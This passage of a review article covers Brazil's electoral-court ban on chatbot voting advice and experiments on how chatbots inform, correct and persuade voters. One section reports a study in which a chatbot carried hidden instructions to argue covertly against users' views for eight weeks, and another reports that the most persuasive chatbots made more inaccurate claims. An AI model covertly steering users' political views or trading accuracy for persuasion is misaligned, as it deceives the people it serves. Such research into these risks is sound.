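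Enforcement was weak from the start. The rule sets no penalty, and electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser explained in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that a resolution cannot create one. Another lawyer, Diogo Rais, told AFP that the court could order daily fines, but companies could challenge the amounts. The court gets content taken down from social networks within an hour or two, but it had years to build relationships with those companies and had none with OpenAI. To try to fill this gap, federal prosecutors agreed under MPF's *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica* (2026) to receive ITS Rio's reports and contact any AI provider that broke the rule.

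In July the court ordered internet companies, including chatbot providers, to file plans showing how they would comply. The TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI filed its plan on 16 August, sooner than Neisser had expected any such relationship to form.

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) describes layers of protection, including the Model Spec, usage policies, trained refusals, automatic detection and human review, with no single filter for elections. The court was worried about voters asking ChatGPT for the best candidate, but the public version's section on vote recommendations gives little detail on that case. It offers only the general rules on objectivity and an assurance that the safeguards are meant to handle it. The section's main practical example is a campaigner who wants messages for a group of voters, which ChatGPT should refuse to write. OpenAI also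 disclaims responsibility for recommendations from third-party apps inside ChatGPT, and reserves the right to distinguish between what its search retrieves and what the model writes. OpenAI redacted some passages, so the court may have seen more.

X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) lists filters, refusal policies and adversarial testing among Grok's safeguards. But X's Brazilian subsidiary, which filed the plan, says it has no technical or legal means to intervene in how Grok works, because a separate American company develops the chatbot. The court can easily reach the subsidiary but would have difficulty reaching the developer. Companies must file a plan to get the registration they need under the rules on paid political advertising. This gives companies that sell such ads an incentive to file, but OpenAI doesn't accept them and X doesn't in Brazil.

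Two days after OpenAI filed, *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, summarised a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all given false or misleading information and recommended candidates. The tests by AFP, ITS Rio and Ekō all show that the ban was not working between April and August. None of them covered the last weeks before the vote, when any changes promised in the August plans would have been visible.

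Opinion in Brazil on the rule is divided. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, written for several digital-rights groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) count the rule among the resolution's improvements. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, object that the resolution never defines a chatbot, and that a handful of judges with limited technical expertise have become Brazil's main AI regulator while a general AI bill is stuck in Congress. João Victor Archegas, a lawyer at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that compliance might require structural changes to the models, since companies can't easily build a separate version for one election.

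The technical objection is the weakest of these. Meta AI was already blocking election questions in Brazil in March, and Google switched its American search page to links within days. Neither needed a new model, because companies can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt for one country. A harder problem is that the rule conflicts with the companies' own standards. OpenAI considers it a fault when ChatGPT refuses a political question without good reason, and promises that the user is in control. Brazil's court wants the chatbot to refuse to choose a candidate even when the user asks it to. A chatbot can meet both standards by discussing the candidates and declining only to choose between them, but a company that has trained its model to avoid refusals will find that distinction hard to maintain.

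### Rules in the EU and elsewhere

The European Union has no equivalent ban. Its AI Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which would require testing, documentation and human oversight. These requirements don't apply yet, and they probably won't cover general chatbots, because the definition depends on the system's intended purpose and no company says it built its chatbot to sway elections. A website that uses a language model to match voters with parties fits the definition much better.

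The Digital Services Act, another EU law, already requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines under that law recommend that AI-generated answers draw on official sources where possible and carry a warning that they may be wrong. This advice concerns accuracy and does not stop companies from letting a chatbot suggest a party to vote for. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority issued a warning after finding that chatbots steered voters to the same two parties.

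In March 2024, India's government told platforms to make sure that their AI did not threaten the integrity of elections, but it did not mention voting advice. Google announced its limits on Gemini in India the same month, weeks before voting began.

The United States has no federal law on what a chatbot may tell a voter about politics. OpenAI supports two bills in Congress. One would ban the knowing distribution of deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and the other would give election offices voluntary guidance on AI. Neither would apply to a chatbot that recommends a candidate. A ban like Brazil's would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech.

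## Experiments on what chatbot conversations do to knowledge, opinions and votes

Brazil's electoral court banned voting recommendations because it feared they would sway voters. In randomised experiments, a chatbot's effect depends heavily on its instructions. When researchers tell it to inform people, it teaches them about as much as a web search and has little measurable effect on their votes. When they tell it to persuade people, it can change a fair number of opinions within ten minutes, but voters seldom have that kind of conversation outside a study.

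### Chatbots asked to inform

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes trials that AISI ran with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. Each person then looked into two of the topics, picked at random, with the help of a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. According to AISI, this held even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

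Taylor and Richey found a similar result in American samples. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, they randomly assigned people to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or without outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantially more than Google users.

Both teams chose national issues that thousands of web pages explain. These trials can't show whether a chatbot would do better or worse than search on a question that few good pages cover, such as who is running for county commissioner.

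Other researchers have built chatbots that answer from a trusted source. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested one using three measures from California's November 2024 ballot, on the minimum wage, rent control and penalties for drug and theft crimes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and drew on the state's official voter guide. The researchers gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or an online copy of the relevant part of the guide, and let both groups consult their source during a quiz.

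The chatbot group got 89 percent of questions right when the answers were deep in the guide, compared with 76 percent for the guide group. The groups did equally well when the answer was on the first page or two. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to the harder questions.

Ash and colleagues also report that the chatbot made people more curious. When both groups were invited to look up a question of their own, chatbot users spent about 20 seconds, or 80 percent, longer on it than guide users. But they were no more likely to find the answer, so they may simply have needed more time. Chatbot users were also more likely to open information about another measure (12 percent, compared with 7 percent of guide users), which is better evidence of curiosity.

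The researchers contacted everyone again after the election. BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people reported voting or which way they voted. Only 913 of the original participants answered, so the study could have missed a small effect.

A second team built a chatbot voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is filed in advance) with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. Those who used the chatbot rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party, and candidate choices that better fitted their own policy views.

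The better fit is encouraging, since Atkinson and Saproza could only predict such a gain for German voters, by comparing Gemini's advice with past votes. The stronger intention to vote is harder to interpret, because people can easily say they will vote after spending time on a voter guide, and BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout in the same election. The Stanford team plans to test a similar tool from the nonprofit VoteMate against the other sources that voters use.

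A third chatbot explained where the American parties stand on the issues each user cared about. Macdonald (2026) reports that Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who belonged to no party. Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and 4 points on others. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi suspects that American politics is too polarised for young people to want to join a side, and plans to repeat the work in Canada.

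These three chatbots drew on sources that researchers had chosen, so they probably did better than ChatGPT or Gemini would on the same questions. None of the results show what happens when a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

### Whether the learning lasts

Metaxa and Engler cite research suggesting that people learn less deeply from AI summaries than from web searches. This is plausible, because someone who opens several pages has to compare them and draw a conclusion, while a chatbot user is given one.

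BallotBot is one of the few political experiments that can test this, because Ash and colleagues gave 1,169 of the participants a second quiz a week later, without the chatbot or the guide. Those who had used the chatbot scored the same as those who had used the guide. Participants also explained how they meant to vote, and an AI model that graded their reasoning rated the two groups equally. The chatbot had helped people find facts but not remember them better than the guide did, and judging by the graded explanations, it had not made their knowledge shallower.

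There was one hint of a difference among the roughly one in seven people who went back to their source during the week. Those who used the chatbot more often did better on the quiz, while those who used the guide more often wrote better explanations. This would fit the idea that chatbots teach facts and longer reading teaches reasoning, but people chose how much to read, and those who return to an official voter guide may simply be better writers. Taylor and Richey found the opposite in the short run. People who used ChatGPT directly had a better understanding of what they had researched than Google users did.

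The effects also depend on who is asking. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured changes in political knowledge and confidence after conversations with a chatbot. According to its subtitle, "engagement and efficacy" mattered more than explanations, where political efficacy is the belief that one can understand politics and have some influence on it. If that is right, chatbots may do least for people who feel politics is beyond them. Jaidka and Furniturewala warn in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

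BallotBot's results are more hopeful. To measure how much effort answering a question seemed to take, Ash and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to answer one more. Among people who had known little about the ballot measure, those with the chatbot asked for about 14 percent less than those with the guide. This happened only when the researchers had told them their quiz scores, so people may need evidence that a tool works for them before it makes politics seem easier.

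### Chatbots asked to correct false beliefs

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested whether warning people about a rumour before they encounter it can protect them from it. Psychologists call this prebunking and compare it to a vaccine that exposes the body to a weakened germ. The experiment began with 5,432 registered American voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election.

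Some participants received an AI-written warning about false claims of noncitizen voting or of inaccurate voter rolls. The control group received AI-written material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Nine in ten participants got their material through a conversation with a chatbot, and the rest through an article with the same content. Everyone then read two published articles containing rumours, for example that dead people remained on the rolls in New Mexico, and said how much they believed the rumours.

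The warnings reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect was still there when 4,385 participants answered again between 11 and 15 November. Belief also fell in rumours the warnings had not covered. Trust in the election as a whole rose before election day, but the increase did not fully last afterwards. Linegar and colleagues attribute this to the result, since supporters of the winner usually become more confident that an election was fair and supporters of the loser less so.

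The chatbot reduced belief in the rumours no more than the article did. Only about 540 people were in the article condition, including its controls, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), an earlier experiment by the same team with 4,293 voters, tested AI-written warnings. If an article works about as well, election offices have good reason to prefer it, because it costs less, officials can check every word before publishing it, and all readers get the same facts. The team is nevertheless working with state officials to develop chatbots that would answer from each state's own laws, according to Caltech's *Using AI to thwart election misinformation*.

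*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had ChatGPT spend three rounds of conversation trying to talk people out of economic misconceptions. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. The fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues also found that a chatbot's slant affected its influence, though the effect was smaller. A chatbot that leans to one side may therefore fail to persuade the people who most need correcting.

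### Chatbots asked to persuade

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for real candidates. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, more than 2,300 Americans first rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates.

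Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters moved towards Trump by a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was "not huge". It was still present in many participants a month later.

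The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people before Canada's 2025 election and 2,100 before Poland's, and found shifts of around ten points. Americans' views of Trump had hardened over nearly a decade, so they were probably more difficult to change.

A shift of a few points on a preference scale does not necessarily change a vote, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 still prefers the same candidate. The Spokesman-Review reports a more useful figure, the share of voters who switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, which was about one in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland.

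Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, studied issues instead of candidates, on a much larger scale. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 issues. Participants talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

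Conversations moved opinions 9.4 points on average, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Two earlier, smaller studies found no such advantage for conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the same for tailoring, since giving the model information about the user added less than half a point. But their participants moved about three points more after a conversation than after reading a message. Their larger experiment is the better guide on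 this question, because a small study can easily miss a difference of that size.

### Why the most persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies for making a chatbot persuasive, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy, offering a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

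Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. The researchers estimated that a model built with ten times the computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart, similar in size but trained differently in the later stages, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having another model choose the most convincing of several draft replies. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore build an effective persuasive chatbot without OpenAI's permission.

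AI fact-checking, which professional fact-checkers tested on a sample, rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy fell in the most persuasive settings:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

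The last row multiplies the two above it. Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would hear roughly seven times as many inaccurate claims, although the share of claims that were inaccurate less than doubled.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies probably arose because a model that has to produce 22 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. A company could therefore make its chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive, so greater accuracy would not protect users from being swayed.

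The Nature study had a similar problem. Vargiu and Nai discussed both studies in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their concern that models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because their information is better on some subjects than on others. If so, rival campaigns using the same model would not mislead voters equally.

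### Chatbots against human persuaders

Whether chatbots are a new danger depends partly on how well campaigns already persuade people without them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds in an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos. A campaign can also show a short video to millions of people who would never agree to argue with a chatbot.

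A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts. Everyone had to persuade by typing, though, which suits a system that can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds. Debaters train to persuade by speaking, and a canvasser on a doorstep can also show that she lives in the neighbourhood.

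Researchers have also begun to measure what people do, because stating an opinion in a survey takes little effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, such as support for a petition. Signing a petition during a paid study is far easier than voting, which requires remembering the argument weeks later and going to a polling place.

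Persuasive chatbots can also make people less hostile to each other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 while it played a Democrat or a Republican. Sometimes it behaved as expected, with a member of the other party disagreeing with the participant, and sometimes it did the reverse. The conversations that broke the stereotype reduced polarisation. However, chatbots don't normally pose as party supporters when people ask them about candidates.

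### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The researchers in all these persuasion experiments ensured that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built an app with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

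After four weeks of getting used to the app, 3,160 people were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used one with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

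The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have shifted 1 percent of voters, well within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent. The open conversation's effect was similar to that found in earlier research, in which dialogues meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories had an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

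The main problem was that the hidden persuader had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the hidden persuader had heard anything about the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app for everyone, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. The passages about it had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

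Timing explains some, but not most, of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. If that effect faded as much as it did in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the effect of hidden persuasion.

Weak models do not explain the result either. The app ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in a separate test one conversation with either model shifted opinions on basic income by at least 0.56 standard deviations. Claude's Sonnet models had also been more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, an experiment that compared four companies' models with human videos and a placebo.

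Velez and colleagues add that secret persuasion loses a company customers. People whose app had the hidden persuader were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted the app as much as the other groups did and used it about as often throughout the eight weeks, so the risk of losing customers is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. A company might accept a small loss of goodwill in return for influence over an issue that matters to it.

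The experiment also tested only one instruction, on one issue. Basic income was meant to be an easy case, because most Americans have no firm view of it and it fits into conversations about jobs or money. But a voter who asks about a Senate race has already raised the subject, so the chatbot does not need to find a way to bring it up.

An earlier test in the same study probably gives the best available estimate of what happens when people ask about a subject and get a slanted answer. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a positive view of social media and others a balanced account. Among 2,922 people, the positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The immediate effect is about half that of an open argument, but about five times that of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

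### What an ordinary question does

The main experiments compare as follows. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so effects reported in standard deviations can't be compared directly with effects reported in points on a scale.

| Study | Chatbot's task | People | Comparison | Effect | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Inform | 2,858 | Search engine | Same gain in knowledge | None |
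| Ash and colleagues | Inform | 1,463 | Official voter guide | 13.7 points more right on hard questions | Gone after a week |
| Stanford Impact Labs | Inform | 2,474 | People's preferred source | Stronger intention to vote, less hostility | None |
| Linegar and colleagues | Correct | 5,432 | Neutral AI-written material | Less belief in rumours | Still present one to three weeks later |
| Lin and colleagues, in AEI | Persuade | over 2,300 in the US | Chatbot for the rival candidate | 3.9 points among Trump supporters | Partly present after a month |
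| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | 36–42% left after a month |
| Velez and colleagues | Persuade openly, once | 1,406 | Chat on another subject | 0.36 standard deviations | None |
| Velez and colleagues | Persuade secretly, for eight weeks | 2,566 | Ordinary chatbot | 0.034 standard deviations | None |

The persuasion experiments differed from ordinary chatbot use. The researchers chose the subject, told the chatbot which side to take, and paid people to keep talking. In the Nature study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A voter in Memphis who asks who is running in the 9th District has chosen the subject herself, uses a chatbot that nobody has told to promote a candidate, and can stop reading after one line. The experiments in which researchers asked chatbots to inform people are the better guide to her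 case, and they found gains in knowledge with little effect on votes.

Most political use of chatbots is practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted real political conversations with AI by purpose. It found that 89.5 percent of users' messages were for seeking information, writing or handling documents, and many were about matters such as taxes, courts and state services. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

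But an ordinary chatbot answer can persuade people because it is full of facts, which Hackenburg and colleagues found did more to change minds than any rhetorical technique. If the selection of facts favours one party, as Forum AI found it often does, voters could drift towards that party without anyone intending it. The social media test suggests that the effect could be real but modest. Nobody has yet measured this effect with the slant that chatbots show on actual candidates.

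It is also unclear whether people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics are easier or harder to persuade than paid study participants. Velez and colleagues expect them to be harder to persuade, because people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged and have the firmest views. People looking for help with an unfamiliar race are an exception, since they have no view yet and are asking for one.

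As a rough calculation, suppose that all of the 8 percent of American adults who used chatbots for election information in October 2026 voted, that each had a persuasive conversation like those in the Nature study, and that every chatbot favoured the same candidate. If one in 25 of them changed sides, about 0.3 percent of voters would switch (0.08 × 0.04). If the effect then faded as in the British experiments, about 0.1 percent would be left a month later. That could change the result only of a very close race, and real chatbots do not all favour the same candidate.

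The Dutch estimate of a three-seat gain shrinks in the same way, because it assumed that everyone who asked a chatbot for voting advice followed it. If only one in ten did, the same share that changed sides in Canada and Poland, the gain would be about a third of a seat. That may be too low, because people who ask for a recommendation are more likely to follow it than people whom a chatbot tries to persuade.

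### Talking it over afterwards

None of these experiments had people discuss the chatbot's answer with friends or family before researchers measured what they believed. The experiments therefore did not test whether such conversations correct a chatbot's errors, for example when a friend points out that a date is wrong or that a candidate would never do what the chatbot described.

In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), about 940 people used ChatGPT to prepare for a conversation with imaginary neighbours who were unsure about a COVID-19 booster or worried about climate change. The study could examine how people question a chatbot, but not how neighbours would respond to its answers. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues put AI inside real conversations between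 people who disagreed, where it suggested more constructive wording to one of them. The conversations improved, but neither person's policy views changed. The AI helped people talk but did not supply a claim for them to dispute.

Conversations with friends may have affected some of the results. Participants in the eight-week study still spent time with other people, and so did the British participants who kept only two-fifths of their change of opinion after a month. Some may have repeated the chatbot's argument to a friend who disagreed, and others may have forgotten it. The researchers did not record who talked to whom, so they cannot separate the effect of these conversations from forgetting.

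Researchers could adapt Druckman and Nelson's experiment on campaign finance to test whether discussion changes a chatbot's influence. They could randomly assign people to use either a chatbot or an official guide, then ask half of each group to discuss what they had learned before answering a survey. They could also vary whether everyone in a discussion had used the same chatbot. The discussion groups should consist of friends and relatives rather than strangers. Mutz and Martin found that people encounter the least disagreement in their closest relationships, so discussing a chatbot's answer at home could strengthen its influence as easily as weaken it.
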